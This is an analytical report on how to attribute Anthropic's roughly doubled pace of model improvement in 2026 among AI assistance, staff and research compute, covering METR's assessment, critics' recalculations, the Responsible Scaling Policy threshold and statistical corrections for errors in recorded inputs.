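The estimate for AI assistance is nearly right, but the estimate for staff is too high and the estimate for research compute is too low. On the recorded figures, staff account for 55% of progress and research compute for 38%, but the true shares are 35% and 57%. Someone using the recorded figures to predict the effect of a chip shortage would badly underestimate it.

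The remainder is accurate only while the two errors cancel. An analyst who obtained the true number of researchers but kept the faulty compute record would estimate AI assistance at 0.31, more than three times the correct figure. Even if neither record were corrected, the errors would stop cancelling once either gap stopped widening. If the research share settled at 40% the following year while the records kept understating compute growth, the estimate would rise by 0.22 with no change in what AI systems contributed.

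### What the published weights measure

Analysts disagree widely about how much weight to give labour. Whitfill and colleagues give it none in their main model because they assume compute limits research. In an appendix, they add labour and find that the result stays the same if staff and compute grow at similar rates, as the earlier formula for wrong weights implies. The rates differ at Anthropic, where staff have grown about 3x a year since the start of 2023, compared with 4x for compute spending in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At those rates, lowering labour's weight from 0.8 to one third raises estimated growth in research effort by 0.13 a year.

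The 0.8 is almost certainly too high for an AI laboratory. Douglas and Verstyuk calculated it as the share of value added that went to employees at US research and development organisations. (The same calculation for the whole US economy gives 0.55.) Value added is a company's output minus its purchases from other companies, so it excludes any rent a laboratory pays a cloud provider for chips. The organisations in the data also do many kinds of research, most of which presumably depends far less on computing than AI research does.

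Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 is a judgement rather than a measurement. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he says he is uncertain and calls 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. If every employee worked four times as fast, research would go 2.1 times as fast with a weight of 0.55, 1.5 times with 0.3 and 2.6 times with 0.7.

Greenblatt's weight applies to speeding up existing staff, and he stresses that hiring more people is much less useful. To allow for this, analysts can raise the growth factor of staff to a power below 1. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* uses 0.4, about the harshest penalty its author had heard of. Tripling the staff would then be equivalent to making everyone work 1.55 times as fast (3^0.4 ≈ 1.55). The weight on headcount would be 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22, compared with 0.45 for compute, or 0.33 and 0.67 after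 rescaling to sum to 1. With a milder penalty, the weight on headcount would be between 0.33 and 0.55, so using headcount directly in Greenblatt's formula probably overstates the contribution of staff.

A 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues used a different method and arrived at a similar figure. Cunningham and colleagues report its estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. This share of spending equals the weight required for the accounting only under certain conditions.

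### When a cost share can serve as a weight

The weight on each input should be its elasticity, the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in that input. The earlier argument for using spending shares as weights assumes that the last dollar spent on each input contributes equally to research. For that to hold, the laboratory must minimise its costs and be able to buy as much as it wants at the going price. Cunningham and colleagues' proof also assumes constant returns to scale, but this assumption is harmless here because the return to research absorbs any departure from it.

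Labour's share of research spending doesn't equal its weight if a laboratory can't get all the chips it wants. Suppose a laboratory spends 40% of its research budget on staff and 60% on compute, but would pay 1.5 times the market price for more compute. The true weights of labour and compute are then in the ratio 40 to 90, so labour's weight is 0.31 instead of 0.40. A shortage of researchers can have the opposite effect. If hiring one more person means raising everyone's pay, that person costs the laboratory more than one salary, and labour's share of spending understates its weight.

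The spending counted must also be for research alone. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on staff and $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so staff accounted for 26% of the total. In the third quarter, when compute cost nearly $10 billion, the share was about 15%. Both shares include sales staff and the chips that serve customers. If research took 60% of the staff costs and half the compute, labour's share of research spending in the first half would be 30%. For that share to reach 0.55 with the same staff costs, research could use only about 17% of the compute. The spending data therefore support a weight on headcount closer to one third than to 0.55, and a chip shortage would lower it further.

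The choice of weight also determines whether errors in the records cancel. The next table repeats the example in which recorded headcount triples but the actual number of researchers only doubles, and recorded research compute grows 2.5-fold but actual research compute quadruples.

| Weight on labour | AI assistance, faulty records | AI assistance, accurate records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
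| 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.33 | 0.12 | −0.06 |

The negative figure means that staff and compute would more than account for the progress. With accurate records, a higher weight on labour raises the estimate of AI assistance, because headcount grew more slowly than compute. The faulty records show headcount growing faster than compute, so a higher weight lowers the estimate. An analyst who tested all three weights on the faulty records would get a range of only 0.04 to 0.12 and might wrongly conclude that the choice of weight hardly matters.

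## A test case: how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI

On 5 November 2026, the evaluation nonprofit METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and credited AI with most of the increase. On 28 November, Tadepalli objected that much of that credit belongs to research compute. They disagree about an input that has no public record, and about how to assign credit, which better records wouldn't settle.

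### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed work inside the company by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, but didn't run its own tests of Anthropic's unreleased models.

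The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of difficulty across tasks gives a ratio anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Stretching the whole index evenly would leave the ratio at 1.9, but an assumption that stretches only the top of the scale, where the newest models are, makes recent growth look faster.

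The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and a slow baseline inflates the ratio. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher than its rate in the baseline period, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

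Based on public and non-public evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That claim is broader than METR's because it isn't limited to well-specified tasks, and benchmark gains may not carry over to open-ended work.

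METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is AI's share of the increase in pace, and its share of all progress is smaller. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or 38% of the total pace. Without AI, progress would have run at 1.18 times the old rate.

The team said the 80% figure was substantially uncertain and thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share of the acceleration. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

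Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Publishing it might not settle the question, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

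### The training-compute explanation

When the acceleration first appeared, increased training compute was an obvious possible explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd examined Claude Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index. He thought the two most plausible explanations were a fluke, perhaps helped by Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and an unusually large increase in Anthropic's training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large.

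A jump of that size could explain a lot of the acceleration. Training a model five times larger on the same data takes about five times the compute. At 6.5 index points per log unit, that adds about 10.5 points, or nine months of progress at the 14.3 points a year in the first accounting example. The comparison is rough because those figures use Epoch AI's scale, and Anthropic's index probably contains different benchmarks. Some of the extra compute would also have come from the normal trend.

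Todd also doubted that AI assistance was strong enough to be the cause. Anthropic's researchers had reported a 4x productivity gain from Mythos Preview, but Ryan Greenblatt thought the gain was closer to 1.6x. A 1.6x gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

One oversized training run brings future progress forward, after which growth should return to its old rate. The later evidence doesn't fit that pattern well. According to Brinsa, adding Anthropic's latest internal models strengthened the case for a sustained rise in pace over a one-off jump. METR also had Anthropic's own figures for training compute, which outsiders lacked and which covered reinforcement learning as well as initial training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its assessment of compute deserves more weight than guesses based on a model's price,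 though Anthropic may still have been partly catching up from a slow baseline.

If training compute kept growing at the same rate, the first step of the accounting attributes the whole acceleration to algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by a larger factor than the total. Suppose algorithms used to supply half the growth in effective compute. For the total growth rate to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before. If they used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

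### Tadepalli's recalculation

With training compute ruled out, research compute remains, and Tadepalli argues that AI assistance would itself have led Anthropic to use more of it. Researchers who can write and test ideas faster need more chips. Accounting for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which labour and research compute have exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. Suppose AI makes each researcher K times as productive. Extra compute then becomes more valuable, because an additional chip adds to the speed of progress in proportion to

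(K × staff ÷ research compute)^0.55

If the cost of extra compute and the value of extra progress both stay constant, the laboratory should keep adding chips until this quantity is back where it started. With an unchanged staff, that happens when research compute has also risen K-fold. Progress is then K times as fast, with a factor of K^0.55 from AI and K^0.45 from compute. On a log scale, AI accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

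Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% is still attributed to other factors.

The proportional increase in compute is the weakest part of the argument. Chips may become more expensive to obtain as a laboratory takes more of them, either because suppliers charge more or because researchers have to take them from training runs and paying customers. Let x be the percentage rise in research compute that follows a 1% rise in researchers' productivity. AI's share of the combined gain is then

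**0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45x)**

The table shows how the share depends on the cost of extra compute. The last column scales the share down, assuming other factors cause 20% of the acceleration.

| Response of compute (x) | Change in the cost of extra compute at each doubling | AI's share of the combined gain | AI's share if other factors cause 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 55% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 71% | 57% |
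| 0.3 | 2.4× | 80% | 64% |
| 0 | no more compute available | 100% | 80% |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that AI's share of the acceleration reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which agrees with the third row. Tadepalli seems to assume that AI and research compute explain the entire acceleration, with compute supplying the 20% that METR didn't credit to AI. If hiring or other factors supplied that 20%, the same cost increase would put AI's share at only 64%.

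Tadepalli considers other ways to support METR's figure. Anthropic may have been slow to reallocate its chips, but AI would account for 80% of the acceleration only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. He finds that hard to believe because he thinks leading laboratories obsess over compute allocation every month. A much higher weight on labour would also raise AI's share, but he calls a 90–10 split between labour and compute implausible because Epoch AI's estimates have staff costing less than research compute. Labour's share of spending suggests that its weight could easily be lower than 0.55. With a weight of one third, AI's share of the acceleration would fall to 27%.

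If labour and compute are complements, AI's share is even lower for any given rise in costs. Faster researchers then gain little without more chips, so the laboratory will pay more for chips. Barlark reports that AI's share stays under 75% in this case even if the cost of extra compute rises fourfold with each doubling.

The argument also depends on a research budget that can grow. With a fixed budget and these exponents, the best plan is always to spend 55% on staff and 45% on compute. A rise in researchers' productivity wouldn't change that split, so research compute wouldn't rise. Anthropic's budget has clearly not been fixed, but it has limits, so research compute seems more likely to respond partially than fully or not at all.

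### Whether research compute grew faster

Research compute can help explain an acceleration only if its own growth sped up, because steady growth already contributed to the old pace. If software progress is now 2.5 times as fast, and AI and a proportional rise in compute produced the whole gain, Tadepalli's argument implies that research compute must be 2.5 times what its old trend would have given, which Anthropic could check. A laboratory whose research compute had been growing 4x a year would have had to increase it 10x in the year.

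The public spending figures are consistent with this but don't show that it happened. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* describes the trend since 2023, but growth may have sped up recently. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Average quarterly spending more than doubled in about four and a half months, a rate of roughly 8x a year, up from slightly under 4x between 2023 and the first half of 2026.

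The timing makes it hard to explain the acceleration this way, because METR's faster trend starts in October 2025 and these figures show the change in spending only in mid-2026. That spending also includes the chips that serve customers, and it would rise if chip rents did. Growth in research compute could still have sped up earlier if Anthropic moved chips to research from other uses.

METR apparently published no figure for the growth of research compute. Barlark reports that Tadepalli found only two relevant statements in the assessment: the finding about training compute, and a forecast that the supply of compute for experiments would not be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. The forecast doesn't show how fast research compute had been growing, and he thinks it may be true simply because Anthropic can add more. METR may have seen the relevant records but been unable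 to describe them.

Interviews give his view some support. One researcher said that people had skipped some experiments when each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said researchers were now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by writing code. But the number of experiments doesn't reliably indicate how much compute they use. Ten small experiments can use less compute than one large one, and a researcher with a coding agent may also waste less compute on failed runs.

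Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's measurements. One snapshot can't show how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI, because comparing an old growth rate with a new one requires figures for at least three dates, all using the same definition of research. Midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety work.

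### Credit for compute that AI led a laboratory to add

Exact records would establish how much research compute grew, but not whether to attribute the resulting progress to AI if Anthropic added the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. For example, AI might double researchers' productivity, and the laboratory might respond by doubling research compute relative to its old trend.

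| | Researchers' productivity | Research compute | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 1× | 1× | 1.00× |
| AI alone | 2× | 1× | 1.46× |
| Extra compute alone | 1× | 2× | 1.37× |
| Both changes | 2× | 2× | 2.00× |

Growth accounting attributes 55% of this doubling to AI. But if the laboratory would have stayed on the old trend without AI, removing AI takes it from the last row to the first, so AI caused the entire doubling. These answers are compatible because the first describes how the inputs combined and the second describes what would have happened without AI. According to Barlark, Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the extra compute for this reason, in which case part of the disagreement is about definitions.

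The row for AI alone matters most for policy. A cap that kept research compute on its old trend would cut the speed from 2x to 1.46x, removing more than half of the speed-up. This is true however one assigns the credit, so Tadepalli's conclusion that his analysis favours limits on R&D compute doesn't depend on that choice. It does depend on research compute having grown as he assumes.

Economists have had this argument about machines since at least the 1970s. In the standard growth model, better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in new machines, and the machines raise output again. Suppose capital has a weight of one third and technology adds 1% a year. Output per worker and capital per worker both eventually grow by 1.5% a year. Growth accounting attributes a third of the output growth to capital, although neither output nor capital per worker would have grown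 without better technology. Charles Hulten argued that the usual residual therefore understates the importance of technical change.

Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare handled the problem in a 1997 study by measuring capital relative to output instead of relative to workers. Capital that merely keeps up with output then gets no separate credit. The same can be done for a laboratory. With L for labour, including the help it gets from AI, and C for research compute,

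L^0.55 × C^0.45 = L × (C/L)^0.45

When compute rises in proportion to labour, C/L stays constant and the whole gain is attributed to labour. In the example above, all of the doubling would be attributed to AI. If compute rises less than labour, compute's contribution is negative, because the researchers have less compute relative to the work they can do.

The weakness of this version of the accounts, for a country or a laboratory, is that it treats investment as a response to productivity whenever the two rise together, even if something else caused the investment. Anthropic may have added research compute because investors offered it more money or because chips it had ordered long before arrived. In that case, the compute would have come without any gain in researchers' productivity, and the 55–45 split would be correct.

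Revenue is a harder case because, if customers' payments for Claude financed the chips, AI led to the extra compute by being useful to customers rather than by automating research. Some research compute may also run the AI agents that help researchers. If so, part of the 36% credited to compute comes from AI labour.

### Working backwards from a doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backward, asking how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has doubled. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

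She first calculates that algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress if training compute keeps growing at its old rate. She lowers this to 2x to 3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, each has an exponent of 0.5, so the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4x to 9x.

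Cotra then accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She estimates that the gain from AI is perhaps 10x today and calls this very uncertain. As in Greenblatt's formula, a 10x gain means that existing researchers work ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many of them.

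Her calculation leaves research compute on its old trend. If it rose in response to AI, the required gain is much smaller:

**gain in labour = (gain in algorithms)^(1 ÷ (u + v·x))**

As before, u and v are the weights on labour and research compute, and x is the response of compute. The table leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

| Assumption | Algorithms 2× as fast | 2.5× | 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
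| Labour weight ⅓, compute on its old trend | 8× | 16× | 27× |
| Labour weight 0.5, compute on its old trend | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| Labour weight 0.55, compute on its old trend | 3.5× | 5.3× | 7.4× |
| Labour weight 0.55, compute rises half as much as labour in log terms | 2.4× | 3.3× | 4.1× |
| Any labour weight, compute rises in proportion | 2× | 2.5× | 3× |

The same doubling of overall progress can imply that AI makes researchers 2.5 or 16 times as productive, depending on labour's weight and what happened to research compute. The weight matters a great deal if compute stayed on its trend, but not at all if compute rose in proportion.

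Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of about 12x in October, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to her estimate of 10x. The figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It supports Cotra's estimate only if research compute stayed near its old trend. In that case, with a weight of 0.55 on labour, a 12x gain makes algorithms improve 3.9 times as fast and overall progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is near the top of METR's range. If compute had also risen 12x, algorithms would improve 12 times as fast and overall progress would be at least six times as fast, far beyond anything METR measured. A rise that large would therefore suggest that the staff are greatly overestimating how much AI helps them, or that improvements have become much harder to find.

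People may be overestimating how much AI speeds up their work. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers did so by a wide margin. Evidence from output depends less on people's impressions. Kwa starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all his models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. But AI-written code could well be longer or less valuable, in which case the gain would be smaller.

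In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This result makes it hard to believe that the newer models add nothing, but it can't be compared directly with a 12x gain over working without AI, because it measures the gain from one model to the next on one well-defined task.

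Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, but the low end of its range is compatible with Greenblatt's forecast.

### Anthropic's threshold

The attribution matters in practice because it helps determine whether Anthropic has reached a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold for dramatic acceleration is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

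Anthropic's own estimates were close to the first condition by the summer. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a later filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

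The first condition is less certain to be met than a headline figure of two suggests. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, the policy's ratio is lower than 1.9. When METR included all developers, it found a ratio of 1.4, which would fail the condition whatever had caused the acceleration.

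The policy's second condition requires only that automated research plausibly caused much of a doubling in pace. AI alone would not have doubled the pace on either estimate. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI's part would have raised it to 1.72 times with METR's share of 80%, and to 1.40 times with Tadepalli's 44%. A share of 44% could still meet the condition, since it would be the largest single contribution in Tadepalli's split. The 27% that follows from a labour weight of one third would be harder to describe as "much".

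Treating the extra research compute as a separate input can lower AI's share of the credit even when AI prompted the laboratory to add that compute. Suppose a laboratory gets a certain amount of help from AI and leaves its research compute on the old trend. AI receives nearly all the credit, and the laboratory may cross the threshold. If the laboratory instead responds to the same help by buying more chips, it progresses faster, but AI's share falls and the second condition becomes harder to meet. A threshold meant to detect AI systems speeding up their own development should therefore credit AI with the compute that it led the laboratory to add. To apply that rule, an evaluator would need to know why Anthropic added the chips as well as how many it added.

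## How the bias can be reduced or bounded

Econometricians have several ways to correct for errors in recorded inputs, or at least to bound the resulting bias. All of them need information that the records don't contain, such as exact figures for a few models, a second measurement, or a limit on the size of the errors.

### Checking estimates against disclosed compute

Some developers publish a model's training compute. An analyst can estimate the same models' compute as an outsider would, compare the two sets of figures, and calculate the variance of the errors on a log scale. If the disclosed figures are exact and the errors are classical, the reliability ratio is

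**R = 1 − variance of the errors ÷ variance of recorded compute around its trend**

Suppose the estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.65, or 0.5 in natural logs, which makes the error variance 0.25. If recorded compute has a variance of 1.25 around its trend, R is 1 − 0.25/1.25, or 0.8. Turning the attenuation formula around then gives the correction:

**true progress = R × (estimated progress + d) − d**

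With training compute growing 4.5x a year, d is again 1.50. A regression estimate of 5.8x a year is 1.75 in logs. This gives 0.8 × (1.75 + 1.50) − 1.50 = 1.10, or 3x a year.

The corrected rate is also uncertain because R is estimated from a sample. With 20 models in the comparison, the error variance is uncertain by about a third, and one standard error either way puts the corrected rate between 2.4x and 3.7x. With 80 models, the range narrows to 2.7x to 3.3x.

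The comparison can also show whether the errors in the estimates are classical or Berkson. The analyst regresses the disclosed figures on the outside estimates and the release date. If the errors are classical, the slope on the estimates equals R. If they are Berkson, the slope is 1 and there is no attenuation to correct. Applying an R of 0.8 in that case would turn a correct estimate of 3x into 1.8x.

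Outside estimates of training compute are hard to test fairly, because developers that disclose compute usually also disclose the model's size and training data, which make compute easy to estimate. To learn how large the errors are for secretive developers, the analyst has to ignore those details and use only the kind of evidence available for undisclosed models, preferably before the developer publishes the compute figure.

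Carrying R from one sample to another is also a mistake. Leading models might vary only half as much around the trend, and with the same recording errors their reliability would be 0.5. The raw regression would then give 41x a year, and correcting it with R = 0.8 would still give 14x. The analyst should carry over the error variance and recalculate R for the new sample.

R does not capture errors that all models of a given date share, but the same comparison can reveal them. If the estimates are right on average for 2024 models and 30% too low for 2026 models, they understate compute growth by 0.18 a year, and measured algorithmic progress is too high by that amount.

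### Regressing in both directions

An analyst without any exact figures can still put limits on the effect of compute by running a regression in both directions, a method the economist Ragnar Frisch showed in 1934. Regressing capability on compute gives a slope that is too flat, because compute is measured with error. Regressing compute on capability and then inverting the fitted line gives a slope that is too steep, because everything else that affects capability now acts as the error. The true slope lies between the two. For AI models, both regressions need to include the release date.

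In the constructed example, the ordinary regression gives 5.2 index points per log unit of compute, while the true value is 6.5. If influences other than compute typically move a model 3.25 points above or below the trend, the reverse regression gives 8.1. The index rises 16.9 points a year, so algorithmic progress is between 16.9/8.1 − 1.50 and 16.9/5.2 − 1.50 log units a year, or 1.8x to 5.8x a year.

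The lower limit is sensitive to the size of the other influences. If they typically amount to 6.5 points, the reverse slope is 13 and the lower limit falls to 0.8x, which would mean that algorithms got worse. The upper limit stays at 5.8x. If the errors are classical, an ordinary regression therefore gives an upper limit on algorithmic progress, and the 20x a year from the regression in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would be such a limit. But actual progress could exceed the limit if laboratories with better algorithms also use more compute, because this lowers the regression's estimate.

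Steven Klepper and Edward Leamer extended the method to several noisy inputs in 1984. The analyst runs a regression to predict each variable from the others, then rewrites each fitted equation as a formula for the output. If each input's weight has the same sign in all of these formulas, the true weights lie within the region whose corners are the estimates. With two inputs, this region is a triangle. If any weight changes sign, the method gives no finite bounds. The method assumes that the errors are unrelated to each other.

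The table applies this to the earlier example, where the true weights are 0.55 on staff and 0.45 on research compute, the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, and their error variances are 0.1 and 0.5. Each cell gives the weight on staff, then the weight on research compute. The columns differ in how much of the variation in progress around its trend comes from other influences, such as luck.

| Variable the regression predicts | Other influences 5% | Other influences 25% |
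|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 0.65, 0.25 | 0.65, 0.25 |
| Staff | 0.97, 0.08 | 1.55, −0.23 |
| Research compute | 0.20, 0.87 | −0.60, 1.96 |

Even in the favourable case, the weight on staff could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.97. In this example, the limits disappear once other influences account for more than 11% of the variation, as they surely do in AI research. Klepper and Leamer show that outside information, such as a maximum for how much of the variation accurate inputs could explain, can restore the limits. It isn't obvious where an analyst of AI progress would get that maximum.

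### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that moves with the true input but has no connection with the recording errors or with anything else that affects the output. A second, independent estimate of each model's compute can serve as one. The analyst calculates

**compute effect = covariance of capability and second estimate ÷ covariance of the two estimates**

with all three variables measured around their time trends. In the constructed example, true compute has a variance of 1 around its trend, so the top of the fraction is 6.5 and the bottom is 1, which gives the correct effect. An ordinary regression divides the same 6.5 by the first estimate's variance of 1.25 and gets 5.2. The second estimate can be much noisier than the first, although the result is then less precise.

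Compute estimates based on a model's size and data could be paired with estimates based on chips and running time. If the information came from separate disclosures, the errors might be nearly independent. For a secretive developer, though, both estimates may depend on the same rumour about the model's size, or an analyst may have adjusted one after seeing the other. If each has an error variance of 0.25 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the denominator is 1.2. The estimated effect is 5.4 points and the estimate of progress is 5.0x a year, hardly better than 5.8x. If the errors are identical, the second estimate brings no improvement. Correlated errors would also make the two estimates agree closely, which could easily be mistaken for accuracy.

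Compute inferred from benchmark scores is also unsuitable as an instrument, because it reflects whatever else made the model do well. Using it therefore gives the same answer as the reverse regression, 8.1 points and 1.8x a year.

A second estimate of compute removes the effect of recording errors but not of selection. Whitfill suggests looking for something that changes compute without changing algorithms, which would deal with both. A late chip delivery or a power shortage might qualify, but either could also affect algorithms, because researchers with fewer chips have more reason to look for efficient algorithms and less compute for the experiments that would find them. OpenAI suddenly shut down a training service in July 2026, but experiments then shifted towards safety and security, so the shutdown changed more than the amount of compute.

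The best instrument would be a compute shortage that occurs just before a final training run, after the laboratory has settled on its methods. There may never be many such shortages. With so few laboratories and shocks, the estimate would be very imprecise, and a weak instrument tends to reintroduce the bias of the ordinary regression.

### Experiments

An experimenter who trains old and new algorithms with the same known compute doesn't need historical compute records, and laboratories' choices can't bias the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind. But outsiders can test only published methods at scales they can afford, so their experiments miss private training data and most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

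A laboratory could run the same test on its own methods by training small models with last year's recipe and this year's. Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales, which would also show whether the gain grows with the size of the run. Tests at a hundredth of the scale of the latest model would be fairly cheap, but the laboratory would still have to extrapolate the results across two orders of magnitude.

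Experiments could also provide the weights on staff and research compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, though they note that this would be expensive. Running the experiment with AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. Laboratories could also, at even lower cost, ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

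The survey would need very accurate answers to distinguish one elasticity of substitution from another. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the correct answers are 1.46x, 1.37x and 2x if the elasticity is 1, and 1.38x, 1.29x and 2x if it is 0.5. A manager could notice that extra researchers were achieving almost nothing without extra chips, but probably couldn't tell 1.46x from 1.38x.

### Simulation and Bayesian models

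If the weights are fixed in advance, an analyst can draw a growth rate for each input from its plausible range, do the subtraction, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the attribution is.

AI assistance came to 0.27 in the first accounting example. Suppose the 90% intervals for growth in training compute and staff each span a factor of 1.5, as with Epoch AI's 4x to 6x for training compute and the common 2x to 3x for staff. Research compute is less certain, so suppose its interval spans a factor of 2, such as 2.5x to 5x. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for AI assistance is −0.01 to 0.55. This interval still treats the weights, the return to research and the growth of effective compute as exact.

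Adding random noise to the recorded compute figures in a regression to represent their uncertainty increases the attenuation, because the figures already contain errors. In the constructed example, doubling the error variance raises the estimate from 5.8x to 11x a year.

Simulation-extrapolation, which Cook and Stefanski introduced in 1994, corrects for measurement error. The analyst adds increasing amounts of noise to the data, tracks how the estimate changes, and extends the pattern back to zero error. As the error variance rises from 0.25 to 0.50 and 0.75, the estimated log rate rises from 1.75 to 2.40 and 3.05. Each 0.25 of variance adds 0.65, so removing the original 0.25 lowers the log rate to 1.10, or 3x a year. The analyst has to know the original error variance, so the method still requires validation.

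A Bayesian model treats each AI model's true compute as unknown and estimates it along with the rate of algorithmic progress. Unlike a correction with a single reliability ratio, it can give disclosed figures more weight than speculative ones. For poorly documented AI models, the results depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumption about compute. As with the adjusted figures described earlier, that assumption should follow the compute trend for the AI model's release date.

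Published attributions rarely reflect the uncertainty in their inputs. Tadepalli's simulations of self-sustaining progress account for uncertainty in staff growth but leave out research compute. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model with single values, though they stress how uncertain these are. The 95% interval on METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up reflects uncertainty in the models' scores. Whitfill's simulations vary the quality of algorithms but treat the input records as correct. None of these gives an interval for AI's share of progress that allows for errors in both staff and research compute.

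### The data that researchers have asked for

Statistical corrections can remove only some of the bias without better records. Cunningham and colleagues name three gaps as the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside laboratories, how research spending divides between inputs, and how much AI systems contribute directly, such as the share of technical advances they produce. The table lists the main requests that affect the accounting.

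| Requested measure | What it would help to determine |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including later stages of training | Algorithmic progress |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate | Growth of research labour |
| Spending on experiment compute, by area and over time | Research compute's growth and weight |
| Spending on running AI systems for research, by area and over time | AI labour's growth and weight |
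| Total yearly research spending, with a suitable price index | Growth of research effort |
| Trials of how much more capable models help researchers | AI assistance, without a subtraction |

They also ask for spending on training data and for tests of autonomous AI systems on real training problems.

The simulation above can show which records would help outsiders most. The next table gives the interval for AI assistance if a laboratory disclosed one or more inputs exactly.

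| Records made exact | 90% interval for AI assistance |
|---|---|
| None | −0.01 to 0.55 |
| Staff | 0.00 to 0.54 |
| Research compute | 0.05 to 0.49 |
| Training compute | 0.08 to 0.46 |
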